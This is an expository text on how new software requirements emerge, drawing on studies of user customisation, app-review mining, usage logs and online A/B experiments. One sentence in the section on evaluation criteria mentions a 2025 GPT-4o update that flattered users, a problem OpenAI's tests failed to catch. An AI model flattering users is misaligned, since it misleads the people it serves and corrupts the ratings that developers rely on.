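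People could also email buttons to each other and change the ones they received. Dourish (1999), in *Evolution in the Adoption and Use of Collaborative Technologies*, recalls that heavy users had as many as fifty on their screens. He considers the social side just as important. The laboratory had to establish that a button copied from a colleague was now "your button", because people were otherwise reluctant to change what seemed to be someone else's.

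Kahler reports in *More Than WORDs* (2001) that non-academic staff also used Buttons, so its use wasn't limited to computer scientists. But it ran only in Xerox's own Lisp environment, and no other kind of organisation tried it. The researchers were also encouraging people to tailor, and a figure for the heaviest users is weak evidence about a typical employee.

### What prompts people to customise, and what stops them

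Wendy Mackay studied people whom nobody was encouraging in this way. For Mackay (1991), in *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software*, the subjects were 51 staff of Project Athena, which ran a network of about 1,100 workstations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They ranged from secretaries to systems programmers. Over four months, Mackay interviewed them in their offices, went through their customisation files with them and asked why they had made each change. These were the most common reasons for customising, and for not doing so:

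| Reason to customise | Share of staff | Reason not to | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed themselves repeating something | 43% | Lack of time | 63% |
| Wanted a changed system to work as before | 43% | Too hard to modify | 33% |
| Something became too annoying | 41% | An upgrade had broken things | 12% |
| Saw something neat | 39% | Not interested | 12% |
| Something broke | 29% | Poor documentation | 10% |

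Mackay didn't give people a list of reasons to choose from, so more of them might have agreed with a reason if she had suggested it. During the four months of the study, Athena also reorganised most of its staff, moved over half of them to new offices and carried out a major software upgrade, which probably made change a more common trigger than usual.

The triggers correspond fairly well to different kinds of emergent requirement. Someone who sees something on a colleague's screen and wants it too has a recognised requirement. Someone who makes an upgraded program behave like the old one had an unstated requirement that the old version happened to meet. The repeated actions are more like VisiCalc's macros. One staff member noticed that she always opened two terminal windows, stretched one and added a scroll bar, so she had the computer do this at startup. She could hardly have asked for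 that before she had used the windows for a while. Two of the 51 said that not yet knowing what they needed was a barrier.

People who cited "lack of time" often meant that they wouldn't risk losing an unknown amount of it. Mackay gives the example of someone with a report due at five o'clock. A customisation might save her twenty minutes, but she gains nothing by finishing early, and if it goes wrong she may have no report.

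Borrowing customisation files reduces the risk, because somebody else has already made the change work. All 51 staff had borrowed at least some of theirs. Mackay, in *Patterns of Sharing Customizable Software* (1990), found that two groups did most of the sharing. The first group, highly skilled programmers, left their files where anyone could copy them, but most other staff found the files hard to use. The second group, whom Mackay calls translators, talked to colleagues about what they needed and prepared simpler files for them. About a fifth of the staff were translators, including only one of the 12 systems programmers.

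### Why most changes stay small

At Athena, 78% of the staff made some customisations, but only 11% customised their whole environment systematically, and all of them were current or former programmers. The most senior technical staff customised very little. They had seen many systems come and go and no longer enjoyed playing with them.

Some people prefer to leave tailoring to someone else even when they could do it themselves. Kahler describes a workshop on a search tool that everyone in a German state's representative office could have tailored. The staff thought it more sensible for the colleague who provided computer support to prepare several versions for the rest to choose from.

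Users also tend to make their changes at the wrong time. According to *Users and Customizable Software* (Mackay, 1990), people customise most when they first join an organisation, which is when they know least about how they will use its software. After that they make fewer and fewer changes, whatever their technical skill. A system that users can change is supposed to capture what they learn through use, but most have nearly stopped changing it by the time they have learned anything to add.

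Users' changes also become outdated. When Athena replaced its standard window manager, everyone who had customised the old one either refused to switch or made the new one imitate it. Only people who had never customised the old one learned the new one as it came. One man had created a shortcut to list files with a command from his previous system, and he still had it after learning the normal command. Others were using customisation files borrowed from a colleague years before. In Fischer and Giaccardi's terms, this is evolutionary growth without reseeding.

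Designers also limit what people can change. Eighteen people at a corporate laboratory used the Information Lens, which let them write if-then rules for sorting their email. The manager in the email example could have written a rule to put the small client's messages in a folder marked "answer today", without a developer having to ask about special clients. But a rule that moves or deletes messages can't draft a reply. Designers of a tailorable system still have to predict which parts people will want to change, though not the specific changes.

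People sometimes get round these limits. Athena's message program, Zephyr, beeped when a message appeared. A programmer who took naps in his office arranged for it to send him 500 messages in a row at a set time, which made an effective alarm clock. He used only the customisation features, which nobody had designed for this.

### Describing the change to a language model

Language models can now write or change a program from a description in ordinary English. This removes the cliff that MacLean's team worried about, at least for people who want something small and new. Litt and colleagues used AI to make a Japanese translation app and a workout timer, and they mention a journalist who made an app for school lunch ideas and an environmental studies student who made a website to track reforestation. Neither the journalist nor the student needed programming experience, whereas in Mackay's study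 only programmers had customised thoroughly. But Litt and colleagues chose these examples to show what is possible, and four examples aren't enough to tell how many people do this or how long they keep what they make.

All four are also new, separate programs. Litt and colleagues argue that code generation helps much less when someone wants to change a program they already use, because most commercial software doesn't let users edit it. Better models won't remove this obstacle, so companies would have to open up their software. Litt and colleagues also ask how separate AI-made tools could share data, and why users should have to describe a tiny change in words when they could make it directly.

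A language model should help the third of staff in Mackay's study who found the software too hard to modify, and the tenth who blamed the documentation. It also shortens the work. Staff's fear of losing an unknown amount of time may be harder to remove, because it was partly a fear of breaking something. Someone who can't read the code still has to find out whether the new version does what they meant, and *Lost in Code Generation* warned that people without expertise often can't tell.

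AI can also take over much of the upkeep, as it did for the expert in *Growing One's AI Tools*, but somebody still has to notice when a tool has failed. A filter that wrongly hides one message a month could go unnoticed for a long time. Researchers could ask people who now build software this way Mackay's open question, and see whether they mention checking and repair instead of "too hard to modify".

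### What a modification proves

Athena's staff spent working time and risked breaking their own tools when they modified them. A modification is therefore better evidence that somebody wanted a feature than a statement to an interviewer that it would be useful, which takes no effort. One man received so many Zephyr messages that he had the important ones pile up on the screen until he dismissed them, while the rest scrolled past in a separate window. He said that the distinction was "painful enough" to justify the work.

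A modification is also precise. The man's files recorded exactly which messages went where, which few people could do in an interview. In Jackson's terms, though, the files are a specification, and a researcher still has to ask what requirement it was meant to meet, because some of the staff's changes were only for fun.

The date on which a user changes a system shows only that the requirement existed by then. The user may have wanted the change for a year but been too busy to make it. A modification alone therefore can't show whether the requirement arose from use or the user had it all along.

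A user's change to a system doesn't prove that the user was right. One programmer rearranged his keys to cope with switching between two keyboards, and then made more mistakes on both. A Lens user copied a colleague's entire set of almost 100 rules, quickly found that they didn't suit him, and gave up on Lens for many months.

A change is more convincing evidence of a requirement when several people make it independently. Other Zephyr users also separated personal messages from general ones, and 85% of users of Lens, a different program in a different organisation, found that distinction useful. Zephyr's developers later built in support for it.

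If users don't modify a system, that is only weak evidence that it meets their needs, since people often adapt themselves instead. One Athena manager noticed that her staff wrote cheat sheets rather than change the software. Litt and colleagues describe a team that tracked its work with index cards on a wall and set aside special areas for some of them. When the team moved to a web-based tracker that couldn't display these areas, it dropped that part of its process, so anyone who studied the team a year later would have seen no sign of the requirement.

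As language models make software easier to modify, each modification becomes weaker evidence of a requirement, because people will build things on a passing thought. While writing their essay, Litt and colleagues made a tool that counted the words in each section and another that tracked requests for feedback. A co-author asked for a copy of the word counter, but the group hardly used the request tracker. When new, both tools would have looked like equally good evidence.

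## Reviews, feedback and usage logs as sources of new requirements

Most people who use a phone app can change little more than its settings, but they can complain about it publicly in app stores, which let them give one to five stars and write a short comment. The company can also keep a usage log, an automatic record of what people press and when. Reviews and logs cover far more people than a field researcher could interview, and they arrive after release, when many emergent requirements appear. However, developers have to find the few useful remarks among thousands and work out what they mean.

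### From five reviews to a requirement

Suppose the developers of the email assistant sell it in an app store, and five reviews arrive in one week:

1. "Love it!!!" (five stars)
2. "Since the update it files my bank's messages under newsletters." (two stars)
3. "Great app. Wish it could write the replies too." (four stars)
4. "Saves me an hour every morning. Now I just need it to draft my answers." (five stars)
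5. "Doesn't work." (one star)

The developers collect the reviews with their dates and ratings and split them into sentences, because one review can contain both praise and a request. They then remove sentences they can't act on, such as "Love it!!!" and "Doesn't work", which reports a fault without identifying it. They classify the sentence about the bank as a fault report and the ones about replies as feature requests. They group the two requests together, although "write the replies" and "draft my answers" have no words in common.

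The next step is to rank the groups. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *AR-Miner*, use a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × volume + w₂ × recency + w₃ × (1 ÷ average rating)

The weights add up to 1. In their main test, Chen and colleagues set them to 0.85, 0 and 0.15. If the largest group counts as a volume of 1, the drafted replies score 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (1 ÷ 4.5) ≈ 0.88, and the bank's messages score 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × (1 ÷ 2) = 0.50. But if the developers rank by rating alone, the bank's messages come first, with 0.50 against 0.22. The developers therefore have to decide whether popularity or annoyance matters more when they set the weights.

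Finally, the developers have to write the requirement, which might be "The assistant drafts a reply to every urgent message and sends nothing until the user approves it." Neither reviewer mentioned urgency or approval, so the developers have guessed at both. They still don't know what tone the drafts should have.

The fourth reviewer connects the request for drafted replies to the hour the assistant saves, which suggests that the request arose from using the assistant. The third may have wanted drafted replies before installing anything. The developers lose that difference when they merge the two into "drafted replies: 2 requests".

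### The first large studies

In *User Feedback in the AppStore* (2013), Pagano and Maalej examined 1,126,453 reviews of 1,100 apps, the top 25 free and top 25 paid apps in each of 22 categories. Two researchers read a random sample of 1,100 reviews and sorted their contents into 17 topics. Praise appeared in 75% of the reviews, complaints about a particular aspect of the app in 13%, fault reports in 10% and requests for a missing feature in 7%.

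About two-thirds of the feature requests came with praise. Reviews that contained a feature request averaged 3.9 stars, compared with 1.8 for those that reported a fault. A team that reads only its angriest reviews will therefore miss many of the requests. It will see reports of faults but may learn little from them, because half of all reviews were no longer than 61 characters, and unhappy users seldom described what they had been doing when something went wrong.

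Most feedback arrived in the first few days after a release. It may still reveal requirements that take months to form, because someone who reviews version 5 on its first day may have used the app for three years. Reviewers rarely say how long they have used it. Pagano and Maalej also noticed frequent complaints about removed or changed features, and took them as a sign that people had got used to particular ways of working. These habits had become requirements, as they had with the searches at Zeta.

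Chen and colleagues automated the filtering, grouping and ranking of reviews, and tested their program on four Android apps. On average, 35% of the sentences in reviews contained something a developer could use, ranging from 25% for the game Tap Fish to 55% for Facebook. They trained the program to recognise useful sentences using a few hundred that people had labelled and many unlabelled ones. For 2,000 sentences about Facebook, the method took about half an hour of human work, compared with an estimated 7.4 hours to read them all.

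One of the four apps, the keyboard SwiftKey, had a forum where users voted on suggestions. Seven of the forum's ten most popular open suggestions also appeared among the program's ten highest-ranked groups. The other three were custom smileys, text shortcuts and support for Thai. "More themes" came first in both lists. But both lists came from people who volunteered their opinions, so the match doesn't show what users who didn't volunteer theirs wanted. The program's ranking was also sensitive to the criteria used. When Chen and colleagues ranked by rating alone, "more themes" fell from first place to 22nd and last.

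### How well programs agree with people

Researchers usually use precision and recall to judge programs that classify reviews. Suppose 20 out of 100 reviews contain a feature request, and a program labels 25 reviews as requests but is right about only 15 of them. Its precision is 60%, because 15 of the 25 reviews it labeled contain a request. Its recall is 75%, because it found 15 of the 20 reviews that contain one.

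precision = 15 ÷ 25 = 60%

recall = 15 ÷ 20 = 75%

Precision is the share of the program's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the real requests that it finds. A program could reach 100% recall by labelling every review a request, so researchers often combine the two in a single figure, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) ≈ 67%

A developer loses a few seconds reading a false alarm, but may never hear of a request that the program missed. Recall therefore probably matters more than precision when only a few users have mentioned a requirement.

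*Analysing app reviews for software engineering* (Dąbrowski, Letier and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 182 papers published between 2012 and 2020. Programs that sorted reviews by type of request had a median precision of 80% and a median recall of 82%. Identifying which feature a reviewer was talking about was harder, with a median precision of 58% and a median recall of 62%.

Even these figures may be too high. The typical test used 2,800 reviews, while a popular app can receive more than 5,000 in a day. Only a quarter of the studies that tested a program's accuracy reported how much the human labellers agreed. *Mining and searching app reviews for requirements engineering* (2023) repeated tests of programs that extract features and opinions, or search for reviews of a given feature, and found them less effective than the original papers had reported.

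Some developers who tried programs that analyze user feedback reported saving up to 75% of the time they spent reading it, but the median user study had only nine participants. Dąbrowski and colleagues concluded that it was not yet clear whether the techniques were good enough for practical use. Their survey ended before developers could use modern language models for this task.

### Sorting reviews with language models

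With a language model, a developer can describe the categories in a prompt instead of labelling hundreds of examples. A prompt in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) lists nine categories, including faults, complaints about pricing and ethical concerns. One category combines suggestions for new features with requests to bring back removed ones. That may suit a team planning its next release, but it mixes people who know what a feature was like to use with people who may only be imagining one.

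*What Users Value and Critique* (Chhetri, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) applied language models to reviews of 292 apps that advertised AI features. The first task was to identify reviews that mentioned such a feature. Meta's open model Llama 3 70B achieved an F1 of 94.4% on 270 reviews. Two researchers had labelled just over 300 reviews and kept only those they agreed on. This probably made the test easier, since reviews that people disagree on are likely to be hard for a model too.

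The models' typical mistake was to guess what an app could do from its name or subject, so they might assume that a music app could compose music. Chhetri and colleagues therefore gave the models a list of each app's actual AI features. Longer instructions didn't always help. Llama 3 70B's F1 score fell from 90% to 79% when the prompt included rules for what counted as AI-related.

The model found 894,000 reviews that mentioned AI features and extracted more than a million opinions from them. Reviewers praised the apps for making them productive, and complained about prices, poor language support, and failures in scanning, recognition and maths. Many of these complaints concern things developers already claimed the apps could do, so they reveal few new requirements.

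Praise may be a better place to look for uses that developers didn't anticipate. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) found that reviewers used such apps for a wide variety of tasks, and advised developers to monitor how people adapt the apps to new ones. For example, a reviewer might write, "I use it to plan my daughter's revision." A filter that follows Chen and colleagues' rules would discard this sentence as mere description because it contains no fault or request, but it may report a use the developers don't know about. In Pagano and Maalej's sample, 22% of reviews described a situation in which the app had helped, three times as many as asked for a feature.

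Studies of other kinds of report show that language models can fail in different ways. *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results* (2026) describes GenTag, a method that separates faults from everything else in developers' own tracking systems, with an average precision and recall of 90%. A rival method based on a GPT-like model was right 99% of the time when it labelled a report "not a fault", but it found only 67% of the reports that were not faults and labelled the rest as faults. A team that relied on it could mistake requests for new features for faults to repair.

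*From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek on reports from bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. GPT-5 judged 82% of the reports correctly, but both models tended to accept invalid ones. DeepSeek was better at spotting these, but still recognised only 44% of them. Developers who used a model with this bias to filter app reviews would still have to do much of the reading themselves, though newer models may well do better.

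Language models can also check the finished requirement, but in *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) their median precision in flagging incomplete requirements was only 33%. This is a problem for anyone working from reviews, because a requirement based on two short sentences is nearly always incomplete.

### Whether users reward the changes

All these scores measure how closely a program's labels match human labels. Even if a program labeled every review correctly, users who had asked for drafted replies could still dislike the drafts.

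In *Crowdsourcing User Reviews to Support the Evolution of Mobile Apps*, Palomba, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2018) studied how the ratings of 100 open-source Android apps changed after developers acted on reviews. They used a program to compare the wording of each useful review with the developers' records of later changes. On average, developers appeared to have addressed 49% of the useful reviews by the next release. The average rating fell by 0.21 stars among the apps that had addressed the smallest share, but rose by 0.20 in the middle group and 0.33 in the group that had addressed the most. The correlation between the share addressed and the change in rating was 0.59.

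Palomba and colleagues don't claim that one caused the other, and they note that developers may already have planned some of the changes. Bug fixes could also explain part of the result. If an update made an app crash at startup, hundreds of people might complain, and a single repair would address all of their reviews and restore the rating. The app would count as a success for listening to users, although nobody had discovered a new requirement. Developers who act on reviews may also be more likely to answer them, and Dąbrowski and colleagues report that replies alone lead some users to raise their ratings.

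The comments of individual users are more persuasive. Palomba and colleagues found 29 cases in which a user complained about one release, the developers fixed the problem, and the same user reviewed the next release. The rating rose in every case, by an average of 3.7 stars. In eight other cases the developers had not fixed the problem, and the second review was also negative. But people who had given up on an app were unlikely to review it again, and the examples that Palomba and colleagues quote are mostly about faults.

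The same study included a survey of developers. Of the 73 who replied, 66 had seen ratings rise after they implemented users' requests. One said a user's suggestion had become one of an app's best-selling features. But fewer than 3% of the invited developers took part, and those who value reviews were probably more willing to answer questions about them.

A star rating covers the whole app, so a rise doesn't show which change people liked. To find out whether a feature such as drafted replies helped, developers could give it to a random half of the users and compare the two halves.

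### What a log adds

Usage logs can include people who never write a review. Suppose the email assistant's log shows that 1,000 people started creating a filing rule and 400 of them stopped at the screen asking for a "condition". It also shows that many users copy a message, leave the app for two minutes and return to paste in a reply, and that hardly anyone opens the weekly summary.

The copying and pasting is the best clue to a new requirement, because users repeatedly take trouble to do something the assistant doesn't offer. They may be writing their replies in another program. The developers could learn this even if nobody had asked for drafted replies.

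But a log doesn't record why users behave as they do. The 400 people may not have understood the word "condition", or they may have been interrupted, or they may have realised that they didn't need a rule. The weekly summary may be useless, or it may be hard to find. People seldom restore a deleted message, but they would object strongly if the developers removed that option because of its low usage. At Alpha, a log could have shown how little the managers used Notes, but not that billing and promotion rules discouraged them from using it.

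Unlike reviews, logs show when a habit began, which helps to tell kinds of requirement apart. As in the NASA plan to record workarounds, copying that starts only after several months suggests that using the assistant created the wish, although some people may have taken that long to think of copying. The assistant's log also can't show how people wrote their replies before they had it.

Developers can combine the two sources. Dąbrowski and colleagues describe testing tools that attach users' comments to the technical record of a crash. The record lists the program's last steps, and users describe in their own words what went wrong. The email assistant's developers could ask a few of the 400 people why they stopped.

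### People missing from the data

In Pagano and Maalej's data, 62% of reviews gave five stars, 12% gave one, and only 4% gave two. Popular apps would be expected to get many five-star reviews, but the small share of two-star reviews suggests that mildly dissatisfied people seldom write reviews. About 90% of reviewers had written only one review, though this partly reflects how the researchers collected the data, since Apple's store at the time started a new set of reviews with every release.

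People who have left are a bigger problem, because most of them presumably leave without saying anything. One reviewer quoted by Palomba and colleagues did say that they were removing an app because it still crashed. But if the email assistant can't read Arabic, people who need Arabic may delete it on the first day. The remaining users will ask for other things, and the developers could follow every request without learning why the app sells badly in Cairo.

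Researchers can lose evidence of new requirements when they clean review data. Chhetri and colleagues discarded reviews that had fewer than five words or were not in English, which helped reduce 3.9 million reviews to 2.2 million. These filters would have removed "Add Thai please" for its length and the same request in Thai for its language. Poor language support was still one of the main complaints in the remaining reviews, so the full set may well have contained many more such complaints.

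Some reviews don't come from real users. Chen and colleagues' formula ranks a review higher if it has many near-copies, which is sensible when each copy comes from a different customer. A rival or pressure group could exploit this by posting the same demand fifty times. The filter wouldn't necessarily remove these posts, because it selects for useful content and a fake request can be clear. Copies are easy to spot, but a language model can word the demand in fifty different ways. A program that groups similar requests well would then put the fakes into one large, apparently popular group.

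Logs are harder to fake in this way, but they raise privacy problems. The assistant's developers would understand the copying and pasting much better if they could read the messages, but these include private messages from people who never installed the app. The developers could record only which buttons people press, delete the records after 30 days, or log only users who agree. Deleting records after 30 days would hide any habit that takes three months to form. Asking for consent would again limit the sample to volunteers, and the developers would learn least about users with the strongest privacy concerns.

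## Randomised experiments on live products

Developers may infer from reviews and logs that users want the email assistant to draft replies, but they can't tell from these whether adding drafts would help. They can find out with an online controlled experiment, or A/B test, in which they give a new version to one random group of users, leave another random group with the current version, and compare what the two groups do. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments*, report that Microsoft, Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook and Google each ran more than 10,000 of these tests a year.

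### From random assignment to a decision

Suppose new users can try the email assistant free for a month, after which 5% of them subscribe. The developers have built a button that drafts a reply, and they have to decide whether to release it. They first choose the measure they will use to decide, in this case the share of users who subscribe. Experimenters call this measure the overall evaluation criterion. If the developers waited until they had the results, they could look through dozens of measures and pick one that had improved by chance.

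The software then scrambles each user's identification number with a formula and uses the result to assign the user to a group. Nobody chooses who gets the button, and each user gets the same version on every visit. The users with the current version are the control group. When the test ends, the developers compare the two groups and release the button if it has raised subscriptions by more than chance would plausibly explain.

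Holidays, news and a rival's price cut affect both groups in a randomised experiment alike, which is its main advantage over comparing one week with the next. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from Microsoft's property site. Over two weeks, a new design did about 2% better than the old one. Comparing the new design's second week with the old design's first would have shown an improvement of more than 11%, because the two weeks differed for other reasons. The rise in app ratings after developers acted on reviews could be misleading in the same way.

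Companies also run A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. If these tests show a statistically significant difference much more than 5% of the time, something is wrong with the experimentation system.

### How many users, and how many false wins

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a rule for the number of users in each group:

n = 16σ² ÷ δ²

δ is the smallest difference that the developers want to detect, and σ² measures how much users vary. For a yes-or-no outcome such as subscribing, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the current share. To detect a rise from 5.00% to 5.25%, the developers need

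n = 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0025² = 121,600

or about 122,000 users in each group.

The 16 comes from two conventions. First, experimenters usually accept a difference as real only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical size of a chance difference between the groups. If the versions are equally good, chance produces a difference that large 5% of the time, or 2.5% in favour of the new version. Second, experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ (80% power). This requires δ to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the 1.96 threshold, or 2.8 in all. The standard error is σ√(2/n), so setting δ to 2.8 standard errors gives n = 2 × 2.8² × σ² ÷ δ², or 15.68σ² ÷ δ². Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer round the 15.68 up to 16.

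Because the rule squares δ, an effect half the size takes four times as many users to detect. This makes requirements that few people have hard to detect. Suppose 1% of users need the assistant to read Arabic, and adding Arabic would raise their chance of subscribing by ten percentage points. The average over all users would rise by only 0.1 points, and the developers would need 760,000 users in each group to detect it reliably. They could easily drop a feature that some people need. Testing it only on people who write in Arabic would work much better, but the developers would have to suspect the need already.

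Even a large test can show a win for an idea that doesn't help. If a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 help, tests with 80% power will detect about 80 of those. Of the 900 that don't help, 2.5%, or about 22.5, will appear to win by chance.

false share of wins = 22.5 ÷ (22.5 + 80) ≈ 22%

The share of winning results that are false depends on how many of the tested ideas work and on the size of the tests. If the tests are so small that their power is only 20%, more than half of the wins can be false. Many people, including some who sell testing software, wrongly believe that the usual 5% significance threshold means that only 5% of wins are false.

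The website GuessTheTest published a case study in which a new page apparently raised conversions by 337%. Twelve of the 75 visitors who saw the new page did what the site wanted, compared with 3 of the 82 who saw the old one. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that detecting even a 10% improvement would have taken more than 41,000 visitors in each group. In the tens of thousands of tests they had been involved in at four companies, they had never seen an improvement anywhere near that large.

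### How well companies predict what will work

Ron Kohavi, who ran Microsoft's experimentation team, has collected estimates of how many ideas improve the measure they were meant to improve. The 2022 paper gives these figures, along with the share of wins that would be false at 80% power:

| Company | Ideas that helped | Wins likely to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% |
| Bing, Microsoft's search engine | 15% | 15% |
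| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% |

These figures are rough because the companies counted in different ways. At Microsoft, another third of the ideas made no clear difference and the last third made things worse.

More recent figures are similar. In *Beyond Winning*, Bellato, Schultzberg and Ankargren put the music service Spotify's win rate at around 12%. They prefer to count how often the company learns something from a test, which is about 64% of the time. A test counts if it ran properly and either found an improvement or a harm, or was large enough to detect an effect and found none (InfoQ, 2025). On these figures, about half of Spotify's tests gave a clear answer that was not a win.

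*Squoosh Bench* (2026) collects 318 past website tests for evaluating an AI system. The success rate is much higher here: the new version won 137 times, or 43%. But these tests were selected, and companies may be more willing to share their successes. An ordinary retailer's checkout page may also have more obvious faults left to fix than Bing does.

People are no better at guessing results when they know what each version looks like. Kohavi's team offered a polo shirt to anyone at Microsoft who could correctly predict the results of six out of eight tests. For each test, the options were a win for A, a win for B or no clear difference. More than 200 people tried and nobody won a shirt. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, slightly fewer than the 2.7 expected from random guessing. However, the team wanted to show that prediction is hard, so it may well have picked tests with surprising results.

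In 2012, a Bing employee suggested displaying ad headlines differently. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer noticed how little work it would take and tested it. Revenue rose so fast that it set off an alarm meant to catch faults. The change increased revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and Bing repeated the test several times, according to the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*. By contrast, Microsoft spent more than $25 million on adding Facebook and Twitter content to Bing's results page, with almost no effect on revenue or use.

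The headline case shows that managers are poor judges of which change will make money. It is much weaker evidence about what users want. Bing found no significant harm to its measures of user experience, but people who clicked on more advertisements may not have found what they were looking for.

Bing's 2013 test of text colours is better evidence about users. Bing made the blues and greens in its titles slightly darker and the black of its captions slightly lighter. People then found what they wanted more often and more quickly, and a second test with 32 million users had similar results. The differences were barely perceptible, so no user would have asked for them in an interview, and someone who saw both pages might not have been able to tell them apart. The requirement was therefore not one that users knew about but left unstated, or one that they recognised when they saw it met, and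 there is no reason to think that using Bing had created it. A large experiment can apparently uncover a requirement that users never become aware of.

Most of the ideas tested were small changes to products that already worked, so a 10% success rate doesn't mean that companies are wrong about 90% of what people need. Bing's developers knew without an experiment that a search engine should return relevant pages. Teams may also test mainly the ideas they doubt, although Kohavi and colleagues point out that Amazon commonly tested every new feature and still had a success rate below 50%. The figures support Humphrey's view that experienced developers have a poor idea of how users will respond, but they don't show how many of the failures a few good interviews could have prevented.

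### When the measure improves and the product gets worse

During one of Bing's experiments, a fault gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, explain that people had to search again and that the advertisements looked more useful beside such bad results. Bing's executives mainly wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue, so the fault counted as a success by those goals.

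Kohavi and colleagues deal with this by splitting the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is one stretch of searching, ending after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 people each have 10 sessions a month and need 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If bad results mean they need 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22,000. But if they also become frustrated and have only 8 sessions, it falls to 17,600. A short test may miss this later fall and show only the initial rise. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion, reasoning that satisfied people return more often, and aimed for fewer queries per session as long as people still completed their tasks.

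That criterion suits a search engine better than the email assistant. A manager who used to open the assistant ten times a day might need only two visits once it drafts replies well, so the drafts would fail a test that rewarded visits. Asking users to rate the drafts is also risky because people may give high ratings to flattery. OpenAI's tests failed to stop this problem in a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model.

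Sometimes the measure is wrong. Some browsers were dropping the messages that recorded clicks when a user left Microsoft's search page. When Microsoft added code that slightly slowed the page, more of those messages had time to arrive, so users seemed to click more.

### Only the options that somebody built

Microsoft's property site tested six designs for a "Find a home" box, including the existing one. The winner increased revenue by almost 10%. The test showed that it was the best of the six, but could not show whether a seventh would have been better or whether visitors wanted something else, such as a map of local schools.

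The email assistant's developers could run fifty tests on the colour, wording and position of the weekly summary, and improve it each time, without learning that people want drafted replies. Before they can test that, somebody has to think of it and build at least a rough version. The idea may come from reviews, logs, field studies or a customer's own workaround. Experiments are useful for rejecting bad ideas from those sources, but a team that relies on experiments alone will keep refining existing features.

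Generative AI supplies many more options to test. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) reports marketing field experiments in which AI-refined designs were concentrated among the best performers. Having more plausible candidates also made choosing harder, and live tests were still necessary. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes new strategies for recommendation systems and tests them on 10% of real traffic. Such an agent could test far more ideas than a human team, but if its goal is to improve recommendations, it is unlikely to suggest that users would prefer a search box.

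### Users who change during the test

Users may react to a change because it is new. Their interest may surge and then fade (a novelty effect), or the change may do better as they get used to it (a primacy effect).

*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which Microsoft changed a button on its news page to open the Mail app instead of the Outlook.com website. The button got 28% more clicks in the new version, but the difference shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people kept pressing the button because they expected it to work as before, and that they also tried the button beside it, which got 27% more clicks. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying users further.

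Most trends that seem to show users getting used to a change are not real. Few users have taken part in the first days of a test, so the result swings widely and then settles. The 2012 paper by Kohavi and colleagues shows a graph that climbs steadily for four days, as if users were learning to like a feature, but it came from an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version. Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which a clear loss turned into a clear win, or a clear win into a clear loss, as users got used to the change.

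That doesn't rule out slower changes. Google wanted to know whether the advertisements on its search page were leading people to ignore advertisements in general, which it calls ads blindness. A page with more advertisements gets more clicks straight away, which can easily hide a small change in users' habits. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) solved this problem with a different experimental design in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

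Google could show extra advertisements to one random group for three months while another group sees the usual number, then show both groups the usual number. Both groups would then have identical pages, so any remaining difference must come from what they saw before. If the first group clicked on 2.7% of advertisements and the second on 3.0%, the extra advertisements would have made people 10% less likely to click.

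The drawback is that Google learns nothing until the three months are over. It therefore added another comparison. Each day, it picks a fresh random sample of people who normally see the usual number, and shows them the extra advertisements for that day only. On any given day, these people and the long-term group have the same pages but different histories. Repeating the comparison daily shows the habit as it forms. (Google tracked cookies, the small files that identify a browser, so one "user" could be a family sharing a computer.)

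Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that users became more willing to click on advertisements after seeing relevant ones that led to good pages, and less willing after seeing poor ones. Google later removed about half of the advertisements from its mobile search page over two years, although a short test would probably have favoured keeping them, and reports that the change was good for both users and the business.

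People may learn to ignore advertisements without minding them enough to leave. In a Facebook experiment with 1,810 users, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82% of advertisements and found that time on the platform rose by only 6%. The experiment measured behaviour and does not show that use created a new requirement.

Google's design could help with that question, though. The developers could give the sorting assistant to a random half of a company's managers in January and to the rest in March, and offer drafted replies to everyone in March. If using the assistant makes managers want drafts, those who have had it for two months should take them up more often. If they wanted drafts all along, both halves should take them up about equally often. The first half may also take up more drafts because they trust the assistant more by then, so the developers should also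 offer everyone an unrelated feature, such as a currency converter. If the first half also uses the converter more, trust is the likelier explanation. This experiment would provide far stronger evidence than the date of a request or a workaround in a log, because the second half shows what the first half would have wanted without the assistant.

### Tests of AI features

The choice of what to randomise affects what a live test of an AI product can show. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes live tests of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Most of them randomly assign conversations, rather than pupils, to versions of the tutor, so the same pupil may have version A for fractions and version B for an essay. This produces more data from the same number of pupils. But because each pupil gets a mixture of versions, these tests can't show whether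 a month with one version changes how pupils work or what they want from a tutor.

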